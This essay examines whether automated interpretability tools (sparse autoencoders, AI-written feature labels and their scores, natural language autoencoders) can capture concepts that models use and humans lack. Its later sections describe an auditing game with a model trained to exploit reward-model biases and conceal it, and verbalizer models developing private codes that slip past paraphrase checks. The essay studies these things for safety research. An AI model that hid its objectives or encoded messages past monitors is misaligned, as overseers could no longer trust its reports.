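# Superhuman Concepts as a Limit on Automated Interpretability

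## What it would mean for a model to use concepts that people lack

Interpretability research tries to explain what goes on inside a neural network. A network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, often billions of them, are learned in training rather than chosen by a designer. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number and repeat any calculation exactly, and still not know why it gave one answer rather than another. Researchers therefore look for a higher-level description of which properties of the input the network represents and how it uses them. For large networks, they now hand much of this work to other AI systems.

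Automated interpretability describes what a network has learned in ordinary human language. But a network that outperforms people at some task may owe part of its skill to distinctions that no person draws. An English description of one of those distinctions could be wrong, vague, or correct in a way that nobody can check, and someone would still have to decide whether to trust it. This problem is already relevant because programs now beat experts at chess and Go, where the experts' own concepts used to be the best available. If the same happens in mathematics or the sciences, models may contain knowledge that no person has yet.

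### Activations, features and concepts

A language model processes text as words or parts of words, passing each piece through a series of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for that piece, often thousands of numbers long, called the activation. Later layers get all the information they can use from these activations.

An activation is a list of numbers, and each position in the list is called a neuron. Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attributes this partly to superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many neurons. The usual candidate is a direction, a fixed set of weights for adding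 up the numbers so that the total is high when the property is present. A pattern that researchers treat as one unit of meaning is called a feature. Barez and colleagues require that the pattern's strength predict whether the concept is present, and that changing the pattern change the model's behaviour to match.

That leaves the word concept. A concept is a property of inputs that a person or a model can pick out and use, so one can think of it as a function: text goes in, and out comes a yes or a no (or a degree). "Is in French" is such a function, and so is "mentions somebody who has died". A model represents a concept when it computes the function and then does something with the result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, take over three tests for this from Jacqueline Harding. Here is how they would go for French:

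- **Information.** The activations have to carry the property, so that a small classifier trained on them (a probe) can tell French text from the rest.
- **Use.** If researchers delete that information from the activations, the model has to get worse at tasks for which the language matters.
- **Misrepresentation.** If researchers copy the relevant part of a French activation into the activation for an English sentence, the model should become more likely to treat the English as French.

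On this view, a pattern can represent something only if it can also misrepresent it. A pattern that could never be wrong about French would be only a trace of French text, in the way that a footprint is a trace of a foot.

None of these tests requires a person to understand the property. Barez and colleagues likewise define concepts as reusable and identifiable across contexts, but say they "need not admit a natural human description". They tie the word "feature" to human-interpretable concepts, which would leave all other concepts without features. It is simpler to let a feature be any such pattern, whether or not anyone understands it. In practice, though, someone has to label examples for the probe. A researcher can run all three tests on French because she already knows what French is. For a property that nobody has thought of, she would have to start with the pattern.

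Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that a model could use concepts people lack, because identifying a representation is separate from interpreting it. Researchers identify a representation by locating it, reproducing the conditions that activate it, and intervening on it with stable effects. They interpret it by saying in human terms what distinction it draws. A network with N possible internal states admits 2^N ways of sorting those states into two groups, and most of these would take an impossibly long description. Pierucci and colleagues point out that most of these possible distinctions are arbitrary and that no model uses them. They sketch a programme of experiments to find out how many of the indescribable ones a trained model does use.

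### What the machine has and people do not

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw two overlapping circles, $C_M$ for the machine's concepts and $C_H$ for the human interpreter's. If $C_M$ lay inside $C_H$, the interpreter could immediately understand every concept the machine uses. The difficulty comes from the concepts in $C_M \setminus C_H$, which the machine has and the interpreter lacks.

The picture of overlapping circles is older than their paper. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used it for chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) used it for language models in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that the overlap is as clean as the circles suggest. For example, researchers at OpenAI found a single neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the sentiment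 neuron. The name makes it easy to assume that the model's concept of sentiment is the same as ours, but it probably differs in systematic ways that nobody has worked out. A concept can therefore lie partly outside the overlap even though its label suggests it is inside. This may be worse for someone judging an explanation than a concept entirely outside the overlap, because nothing about the label looks strange.

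It also matters whose concepts the circle $C_H$ contains. Any one reader will lack many of a model's concepts, perhaps because they never studied organic chemistry, but they can learn these from a textbook. Superhuman concepts are those that no human yet has, and they vary considerably in how hard they would be for a person to learn.

Some concepts that people lack merely have no name, and a person can learn them in a minute. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) added one invented word to Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small language model, and trained only the numbers that represent that word, using examples that asked for the kind of answer it named. The new word made the model answer in a single sentence. When asked for synonyms, the model listed "absence" and "no", which seemed odd but defensible to the researchers, and "lack", which seemed less related to the meaning.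 The paper calls "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that has a real effect on the model but that people would not have guessed. The example is modest, since the paper describes the experiment as informal and short answers are already familiar to people. They did not know that, for this model, "lack" is close to "in one sentence", but that can be explained in one line.

People can learn other concepts only with long effort, help, or both. The best example comes from AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy. Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from its activations that carried information absent from human games, and turned them into chess puzzles for four of the world's top grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture with the rook on h5, whereas AlphaZero plays its queen to c1 to regroup its pieces on the other side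 of the board. After studying such examples, the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often. The study is good evidence that people can learn some superhuman concepts. But it tested only four people, who were among the best-prepared learners alive, so it is weak evidence about how many of these concepts people can learn, or which people can learn them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if nobody can effectively translate it into human terms. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the hope that few or none of these concepts matter to a model's behaviour. Nobody can give an example of an alien concept, however long they search, because getting the example across would show that people can learn the concept. Researchers could still point to one by giving the coordinates of a pattern in the model, the texts on which it is active, and what happens when they suppress it.

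A pointer to an alien concept looks just like a pointer to a concept that people will work out in five years. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, surprised human experts with its 37th move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, which it went on to win. Hewitt and colleagues, writing nine years later, say that nobody yet understands the general concept behind the move, but claim only that AlphaGo *may* have had one. Nine years without understanding the move could mean that AlphaGo used a concept people will eventually learn, that it used an alien one, or that it used no concept at all and a long search through possible games happened to end on that move.

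### Explanations by machine, and who decides what counts

Automated interpretability uses AI systems to write, test and refine explanations of a model's internals. In the classical procedure, as Barez and colleagues describe it, software first splits the model's activations into features. A language model then reads texts on which one feature is strongly active and writes a guess, for example that the feature responds to Python code for reading and writing files. Another language model, given only this guess, predicts how strongly the feature will respond to new texts. The closer the predictions are to the real responses, the higher the guess scores. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), an agent also chooses which features to examine and refines its explanations over repeated rounds.

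Research is empirical, in the sense used here, when a measure of success already exists and the job is to do well on it. A machine can do this work because it can run the procedure, check its score, change something and run it again. Research is conceptual when somebody first has to decide what would count as success. Barez and colleagues divide the work between people and AI systems in much the same way, recommending that "humans set criteria and automation applies them".

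Suppose a team's explanation of how a model adds numbers gives the same sums as the model on every test. The explanation then meets the standard of behavioural faithfulness, which compares only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require a faithful explanation to match the model's intermediate activations at each layer, because two quite different procedures can produce the same sums. The team can test its explanation against either standard by experiment, but it has to choose the standard on other grounds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not think a single choice would suit every purpose, since someone who wants to steer a model roughly needs less precision than someone who has to guarantee its safety. They leave open what makes one valid explanation better than another.

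A conceptual question becomes an empirical one once someone writes down a criterion that others accept, and sometimes it becomes conceptual again. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, describe how several interpretability methods became popular because of convincing case studies, then did no better than random baselines when others tested whether they helped anyone. Early claims for machine-written explanations of neurons also failed under stricter evaluation. After such failures, people have to ask what the old test was measuring, because running it more often doesn't help.

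### The argument in four steps

The argument that superhuman concepts set a limit to automated interpretability goes like this:

1. Today's scalable methods express their results in human concepts.
2. Successor models, meaning the later and more capable ones that today's methods would have to explain, will rely on concepts that humans lack.
3. More runs of the same methods cannot recover these concepts.
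4. So progress needs a new account of explanation, which is conceptual work, and more experiments will not supply it.

The claim about today's methods has the most evidence behind it. Barez and colleagues note that most interpretability research concentrates on concepts that people readily understand, and that work on the others has hardly begun. Pierucci and colleagues suspect a selection effect. Probes start from labels that people supply, and even when researchers start without labels, they commonly judge the result by whether people can give it a coherent label. Everything found inside models may look so familiar because of where people have been looking. But the word "express" in step 1 matters, because a sparse autoencoder does not need a human concept to find a feature. This separate network, which usually does the splitting into features, rewrites activations as a sum of a few features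 from a large learned list. Human vocabulary enters afterwards, when another model writes the label. Researchers quite possibly already have superhuman concepts in their lists, under bad labels.

The claim about successor models is a forecast. Hewitt and colleagues expect superhuman machines to widen the gap, much as the interpretability researcher Chris Olah predicted in 2019 that the abstractions of models well past human level would grow increasingly alien. Anwar and colleagues add that nothing in a network constrains it to human-like concepts. But language models learn mostly from what people have written, so Pierucci and colleagues themselves expect a large overlap with human concepts. Superhuman performance would not prove that a model uses concepts people lack, either. Schut and colleagues list three places such performance can come from: computing power, new ways of reasoning over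 existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not have. A program that could out-argue every human debater, for instance, might use only familiar rhetoric, but work faster and draw on more facts.

Whether more runs could recover the missing concepts depends on what counts as "the same methods". If the labelling model may use only short phrases made of existing words, some concepts will stay out of reach however often it tries. But Hewitt and colleagues consider the objection that a long enough description in existing words might capture any concept, and they partly accept it. They want new words because they find such descriptions too cumbersome to think and talk with. If that is the only obstacle, researchers could let the automated system write longer descriptions or coin words, and score it as before.

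The inference to the conclusion looks even weaker when we distinguish between kinds of machine-only concepts. The existing scores should be good enough for concepts that merely lack a name. For concepts that take long effort to learn, Schut and colleagues measured whether grandmasters found more of AlphaZero's moves after the lessons than before. They had to devise this measure, which differs from the agreement between predicted and real activations, but they didn't need a new theory of explanation. For alien concepts, any measure that relies on a person's understanding must fail, and researchers really would have to decide what else an explanation could be. The four steps therefore fully support their conclusion only if successor models depend on alien concepts, or on so many hard but learnable ones that nobody has time to learn them.

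## How AI systems label the features of a model

Whether more runs of current methods could recover a model's unfamiliar concepts depends on where those methods could lose a concept. Human vocabulary has almost no influence on how a sparse autoencoder splits activations into features. It does influence the next steps, when researchers collect the passages on which a feature fires (has a value above zero) and when language models write and test the label.

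### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, with one number for each feature, and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, write the two steps as

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

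The $W$ terms are tables of weights and the $b$ terms are constants, and training sets them all. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Training looks for the weights and constants that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the summed squared differences between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a sparsity penalty, the sum of the values in $f$ multiplied by $\lambda$, a number that the researchers choose. Suppose that switching on one more feature, with a value of 2, would cut the reconstruction error by 0.5. This would lower the total loss if $\lambda$ is 0.1, because the penalty would rise by only 0.2, but raise it if $\lambda$ is 0.5, because the penalty would rise by 1. Training therefore leaves most features off. *Automatically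 Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, of which fewer than 60 were on at a time.

The autoencoder needs only unlabelled activations, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) stresses, so it can learn a feature for a concept that no human has.

An autoencoder could miss a superhuman concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. Evidently the features did not capture some of what GPT-4 relies on. An autoencoder's features also depend on the texts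 it is trained on. Autoencoders trained on ordinary text generally lack a good feature for refusing harmful requests, whereas those trained on chat conversations have one. Presumably, to learn a feature for a concept that a model uses only in advanced mathematics, an autoencoder needs enough such mathematics in its training texts.

### Writing a label

To find out when each feature fires, Paulo and colleagues ran ten million tokens (words or parts of words), cut into short stretches, through the model and its autoencoder. In the autoencoder with 131,000 features, an average of 15% never fired on this sample. For each feature that fired often enough, the researchers showed a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the tokens that set off the feature marked, and Llama wrote a short description of the feature. They put the cost at \$200 per million features, and expected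 the method to do badly on any feature that depends on a longer stretch of text than Llama was shown.

The choice of passages has a large effect on the label. When Paulo and colleagues used only the passages on which a feature fired most strongly, the labels were concise and specific but did not cover its weaker firing. Passages drawn from the whole range of strengths gave labels that were sometimes too broad to be informative. Sharkey and colleagues cite a more worrying result, in which human annotators gave very different meanings to the same direction in BERT, an older language model, depending on which collection of texts the examples came from. Annotators will mistake one concept for another if the collection lacks the passages that distinguish them.

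Sharkey and colleagues also warn that interpreters who read the examples that most strongly activate a feature may project their own understanding onto a model that uses unfamiliar concepts. This method often produces plausible explanations even for arbitrarily chosen directions. A plausible label is therefore weak evidence of what a feature represents, and researchers need some way to score labels.

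### Scoring a label

The scoring method comes from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), which applied it to single neurons rather than to sparse autoencoder features. GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Using only the explanation, a model then predicted how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of a passage. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and 0 means the two have no linear relationship.

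Over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. The researchers at OpenAI gave several reasons for caution. They had asked for short explanations, and a neuron might do something too complex to describe briefly, perhaps because it responds to many unrelated things. It might also "represent single concepts that humans don't understand or have words for". The researchers thus raised the possibility that automated interpretability would run into superhuman concepts in its first large demonstration. They added that even a high-scoring explanation describes a correlation, so it could fail badly on texts unlike those in the test.

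Simulation is expensive, and researchers have usually run it only on passages where the feature fires. Paulo and colleagues object that a sparse feature is inactive on nearly all text, so a label should mainly help a reader tell passages where the feature fires from passages where it doesn't. Their detection score tests this by giving a scoring model the label and a mixture of passages, and having it predict whether the feature fires anywhere in each one. A variant called fuzzing highlights some tokens in each passage, and the model predicts whether the feature fires on those tokens. A label that names the right words but the wrong contexts may do well on fuzzing and worse on detection. Both tests cost far less than simulation, about a thirtieth as much as the version that predicts one token at a time.

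To check these scores, Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate how well the explanations matched the passages. The people's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. These correlations are evidence that the scores are not just noise. They are weaker evidence that the scores are reliable for unfamiliar concepts, because people can only rate an explanation by whether they see its connection to the text.

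### What 14 right answers out of 20 can mean

Suppose a labelling model proposes the label "technical text" for a feature, and a researcher tests the label on 20 passages. The feature fires on 10 of them, all technical. It does not fire on the other 10, but 6 of those are technical too.

| Passages | Does the feature fire? | Prediction from "technical text" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 technical | yes | fires | 10 |
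| 6 technical | no | fires | 0 |
| 4 other | no | silent | 4 |

The label gets 14 of 20 right, or 70%, where guessing would get about 50%. This is an ordinary score. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and treats them as a sign that most of the explanations are faithful. (The labels in that study tend to miss firing passages because they describe the strongest examples, whereas the invented label errs by being too broad.)

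The 70% score could arise in two quite different situations. The 10 firing passages might all be instructions for repairing machines, while the 6 silent technical passages are computer code and medical abstracts. In that case, the concept is familiar and the label is just vague. Or the model might separate the 10 from the 6 by a property that is useful to it but that no person has ever identified. The score would be the same in both situations because it depends only on the table, which would be identical. A more accurate scoring model would not help, because this one applied "technical text" correctly to all 20 passages.

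The researcher can try another label. If "instructions for repairing machines" gets 20 out of 20 and keeps doing well on new passages, the first label was vague and the concept has a name. But no number of failed labels can show that the concept has no name, because the next label might be right or the feature might have some other defect.

A high score can hide an unfamiliar concept as well. If only 1 of the 10 silent passages had been technical, the label "technical text" would have got 19 out of 20 right for the same feature. Silent passages drawn at random from the web are mostly about unrelated subjects, so they make vague labels look good. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore includes harder cases in its tests. Its scoring models are given 50 random silent passages and up to 50 more on which the feature is silent but another feature with a similar direction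 fires. Two language models write the labels and each tests the other's, so neither scores its own labels, but both learned their concepts largely from human writing.

### Agents that test their own labels

The labelling model in the classical procedure receives its 40 passages once and cannot test its explanation. Newer systems test and revise explanations in a loop. In Han and colleagues' system, one role proposes four explanations of a feature, and others write test passages for each, measure how strongly the feature fires on them, and decide whether to accept, reject or refine the explanation. Neuronpedia, a public library of features, described one feature as responding to English negative contractions with "n't". Han and colleagues' system tested "won't" and "don't", found no activation, and narrowed the label to the end of "can't".

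Han and colleagues compared their labels with Neuronpedia's on 10 features from each of four layers in three models. They measured how reliably passages written from each label set off the feature. In the last layer tested in GPT-OSS-20B, the score was 0.12 for Neuronpedia's labels and 0.67 for theirs. Accuracy at predicting the feature's response to existing passages improved much less, and in one case not at all. The sample is small, but the results suggest that many one-shot labels describe the examples they came from without capturing what sets off the feature.

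The agents in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* write 12 prompts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then rank competing labels on seven measures. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2 language models, the one-shot label was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting. After refinement, every leading label mentioned informal French, which the one-shot label had missed. A refined label ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

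These win rates by themselves give little reason to think that refinement helps, because each contest set a single one-shot label against as many as four refined ones. If all five labels were equally good, a refined one would still win four times out of five by chance. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that figure, and the result for GPT-4o mini is below it. The French example is better evidence than the average.

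*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. Its agent writes prompts that fit the label and boundary prompts that are close in meaning but fall outside it. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of fitting prompts on which the feature fires and the share of boundary prompts on which it does not fire. If the prompts behaved like the 20 invented passages, "technical text" would get 10 out of 16 on the first share and 4 out of 4 on the second, for a score of about 0.77. But the agent requires at least 0.8 on each share, so it would reject this label and look for a narrower one, for up to 10 rounds. On 100 features of a small Gemma model, the agent scored 91.4%, against 78.3% for the method of Han and colleagues. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, reached 94% on 25 features when run without a budget, but used about 17 times as many tokens.

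Liu and colleagues also label each feature by its effect on the model's output, then examine how this label relates to the one for the text that activates the feature. Among features with reliable labels of both kinds, 70.7% had labels that were not equivalent in meaning. As an illustration, they describe a feature that activates on words about cats and, when amplified, makes affectionate words such as "cute" more likely. Paulo and colleagues found a real feature that had no simple description of its activating text, with a detection score of only 0.6, but that made the model produce words related to reputation.

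To describe when a feature fires, an interpreter has to approximate all the computation that leads up to it. Paulo and colleagues expect this to be hard when the model is very capable and the task is difficult. The feature's effect on the output might still be easy to describe. For example, an interpreter might never work out how a strong medical model recognises a certain group of scans, but still learn that the feature that fires on them makes the model recommend a biopsy.

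### Where human concepts come in

Agents remove some of the dependence on a fixed collection of texts. Liu and colleagues can insert every token in the model's vocabulary into a short template and record which ones activate the feature, without guessing the subject in advance. With this evidence, their agent reached 88.5%, close to the 91.4% it reached with Neuronpedia's examples. But short templates only show how a feature responds to short inputs, and a language model still has to come up with any longer test passages. Boundary prompts are supposed to be close in meaning to the label, and the model that writes them judges closeness much as people do. If the concept's real boundary is somewhere people wouldn't think to look, these prompts may never test it.

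*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a model to judge whether each feature is high-quality and has a single meaning. The instructions tell the model to be wary of vague explanations such as "things" or "context words", to accept a list of terms only if they describe one unified property, and to reject features that mix unrelated meanings. These are sensible rules against bad labels, but a feature for a concept without a name would often look like a mixture of unrelated meanings, because the judge would not see what unites them. Such a filter would tend to remove superhuman concepts from the results before anyone could study them.

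The scorer's reading has the same effect. Liu and colleagues give a feature a low score if their judge finds no coherent relation between what activates it and what it does. They compared the judge with two interpretability researchers on 40 features, and agreement on whether a feature passed was 95% and 92.5%. The more closely the judge imitates people, the more reliably it will mark down a connection that the model uses but people don't recognize. Removing the labels does not avoid this. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) proposes intruder detection, in which the judge looks for the passage that does not belong with the others. This test doesn't require putting the concept into words, but the judge still has to see what the other passages have in common.

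Probes depend on human concepts because researchers must label the texts used to train them. Sharkey and colleagues point out that probing works only for concepts that someone has defined precisely enough to label, so it can find only what people were already looking for. A probe for "technical text" might classify the 20 invented passages very well, since a model's activations probably carry that information. It would do so whether or not the model uses the information, and it would not reveal the distinction between the 10 passages and the 6.

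Human labels can also be less accurate than what the model has learned. CoLA is a standard collection of sentences that people have labeled as grammatically acceptable or unacceptable. In work that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers found a single sparse autoencoder feature that was more accurate than these labels. A probe trained on the labels would have learned to reproduce their mistakes. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* suggests that methods that start without a list of concepts may be more appropriate where AI systems outperform people. But even agents that search for features often start with such a list. The search in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, for example, needs groups of prompts that someone has already sorted by language or topic.

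### Longer labels and new words

A defender of automated interpretability can reply that none of this limits labels to concepts people already have words for. For example, one label that Han and colleagues produced describes a feature that fires strongly on the exact token "terrestrial", fairly strongly on fragments of it, and weakly on "aquatic" when it appears next to "terrestrial" in a list of habitats. English has no word for this property, and nobody had any reason to think of it before, but anyone can understand the description. Neuronpedia's label for the same feature described land-based contexts such as habitats and animals, the closest familiar concept.

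The agent didn't need to have the concept in advance, either. It proposed something ordinary, and the model's activations showed where the proposal failed. Repeating this could in principle move a label far from the original proposal. If the description gets too long to use, researchers can teach the model an invented word, as in the experiment that found "lack". *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* tests this approach by asking the model to define its new word in English, then replacing the word with the definition. The definition passes only if the model behaves the same way, even if it sounds strange. Natural language autoencoders go further and do without the list of features. One model turns a whole activation into text, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that text.

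The reply is a good one, and researchers could reverse their usual preference for short labels. Paulo and colleagues plan to reward brevity in future scores because they find shorter labels more useful. A score meant to find unfamiliar concepts might reward length instead, as long as the label has to predict which new passages the feature fires on. Without that condition, a label could list the 10 passages on which the feature fired.

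But the agents can only test the ideas they come up with. According to their designers, the agents that found the French feature generally have weaker test cases for abstract or context-dependent features, and most superhuman concepts would probably be of this kind. "Terrestrial" is an easy case because the oddity is in the spelling and the evidence fits on one line. If an agent did arrive at a correct label three pages long, the scoring model could apply it to many passages and give it full marks, even if no person could follow it.

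## How activations are translated into text

A natural language autoencoder turns a whole activation into text and then turns the text back into an activation. It may describe a concept that a sparse autoencoder missed and that therefore never got a label. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). Nobody has to supply concepts or labelled examples, so the text could describe something no researcher thought to look for. Whether it could describe something no person has a concept of depends on how training affects the text.

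### From an activation to text and back

The researchers first choose a language model to study, called the target, and one of its layers, often about two-thirds of the way through the model. They run ordinary text through the target and record the activation $h$ at that layer for one token. Then they make two copies of the target and retrain them.

The first copy, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text. A language model begins by converting each token of its input into a list of numbers. The verbalizer's prompt contains a placeholder token, and the researchers replace this token's numbers with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The rest of the prompt asks for an explanation in four or five snippets, which the verbalizer writes in the usual way, one token at a time.

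The second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. It keeps only the target's layers up to the chosen one. It reads the verbalizer's text, and the researchers take its activation at the last token and apply a learned adjustment (multiplying by a table of weights and adding a constant) to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Training adjusts both copies to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2$$

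which is the same reconstruction error as in a sparse autoencoder, averaged over many activations and texts. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer's weights affect the error only through the words it happens to pick, so it has to learn by reinforcement. In the version for publicly available models, it writes several candidate texts for each activation, and training makes the texts with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely.

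The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

A system that always outputs the average activation $\bar{h}$ would score 0, and a perfect system would score 1.

### What keeps the text readable

As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, this objective does not require the text to mean anything to a person. Early on, when they started from plain copies of the target, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never processed an activation in place of a word. In some of these runs, the text degenerated into garble while the fraction of variance explained went up, so the reconstructor was evidently getting information from text that no one could read.

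Training now begins with a phase in which the researchers cut passages off at random points, record the target's activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise each passage. They request the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next, and what the model must be "thinking about" at that point. They admit that this prompt is leading. They then train the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This phase alone typically explains 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Joint training raises that to between 0.6 and 0.8, with each doubling of the training steps adding about the same amount.

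During joint training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer close to where it started. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as a measure of how far the verbalizer's probabilities for each next token have moved from the ones it gave just after the starting phase. For example, training would discourage an odd choice of word that improved the reward by 0.02 but added 0.05 to the penalty, but would favour the same word if it improved the reward by 0.10 for the same penalty.

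The text is readable because the researchers anchored it to Claude's idea of what a language model attends to, which Claude learned largely from human writing. If the target represents a distinction that no person makes, the verbalizer can try to describe it in ordinary words within about 500 tokens, use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way if the gain outweighs the penalty, or leave it out, which makes the reconstruction slightly worse. Reading the output of the garbled runs would not show whether they preserved more of these distinctions or just found a compact code for ordinary ones.

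### What the texts have revealed

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it. At the end of that line, before the model had written the second, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit. To check this, the researchers edited the text, changing the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the target's activation. When they made this change to the activation strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, though the intervention worked only about half the time.

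The method has also led to unexpected findings. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts repeatedly mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, and sometimes before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and later found such examples.

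Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares its new tool with sparse autoencoders most directly in an auditing game. The audited model is a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that lists 52 supposed biases of reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training). They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent wins if it discovers that the model knows of the biases and is exploiting them. Agents with the new tool but no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time, and agents without the tool won less than 3% of the time even when they had other interpretability tools. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, which was one of the biases, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connected them.

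This comparison is encouraging because both tools learned only from generic text, not from the invented documents. However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the model under audit, so its weights already contained some of what the documents had taught. Its advantage was also narrow. The agents did not find significantly more of the individual quirks, and the output of an autoencoder trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Most importantly, somebody had already written the hidden idea down in English. The game shows that the method can recover an idea that was missing from a sparse autoencoder's list but that people would recognise when they read it.

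Most of the other evidence has the same restriction, because researchers have ground truth about an activation only where they can anticipate what it contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests of this kind. Scores rose during training on all five, though sometimes only slightly, as when Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on the classification test. The team adds that a language model given the original input would probably do well on all of them.

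*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a harder kind of question, about things the target can't or won't state when asked. It trains autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and gives the model English essays by people with nine different native languages. To check that the knowledge is hidden, the researchers also ask Qwen3-8B directly, in 32 different wordings. The correct answers come from records about the writers, so the test doesn't need a person who can recognize a writer's native language from the prose. A test like this could therefore test for a skill that exceeds any reader's, but somebody still had to think of asking about native language.

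### False claims and private codes

The verbalizer's texts often contain plainly false claims. For example, the text for a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme are true more often than claims about names and quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more reliable than claims that appear once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but it should have fallen if better reconstruction required truer claims.

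Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the text carried hidden information beyond its plain meaning. Shuffling the snippets, paraphrasing them or translating them into French each reduced the variance explained only slightly, and the reduction did not grow during training. Condensing the text to two or three sentences or removing contradictory claims reduced it much more, but these changes remove content, so the larger drop is not evidence of hidden information.

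The test works well for codes that depend on spelling or word order, but is much weaker against codes made of ordinary meanings. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "royal court" whenever the target detected some property that has no name, and the reconstructor had learned to respond to that phrase. Translating it into French as "cour royale" would barely change the reconstruction, because the translation preserves the false claim.

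Verbalizers and reconstructors have developed private codes in at least one controlled setting. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) built an artificial environment in which the researchers knew exactly what each activation contained. Verbalizers and reconstructors that trained together consistently developed codes in the form of false wording that the reconstruction depended on. The gap between how often claims were grounded and how often they were true ranged from 0.30 to 0.80. Two natural changes to the training did not fix this. One rewarded the verbalizer for grounded claims, but its score rose only because different sentences now counted towards it. The experiment doesn't show how common such codes are in large models such as Claude. On an autoencoder that other researchers had released for Qwen-2.5-7B, the explanations passed the reconstruction test by conveying the gist.

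Šekrst and Geld think the test itself is the problem. To rebuild an activation, a text only has to identify it, which it can do without describing it correctly. They imagine an explanation in which the activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording happened to change the reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early result consistent with this. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, found that his explanations identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear classifiers did better at sorting the same activations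 into categories.

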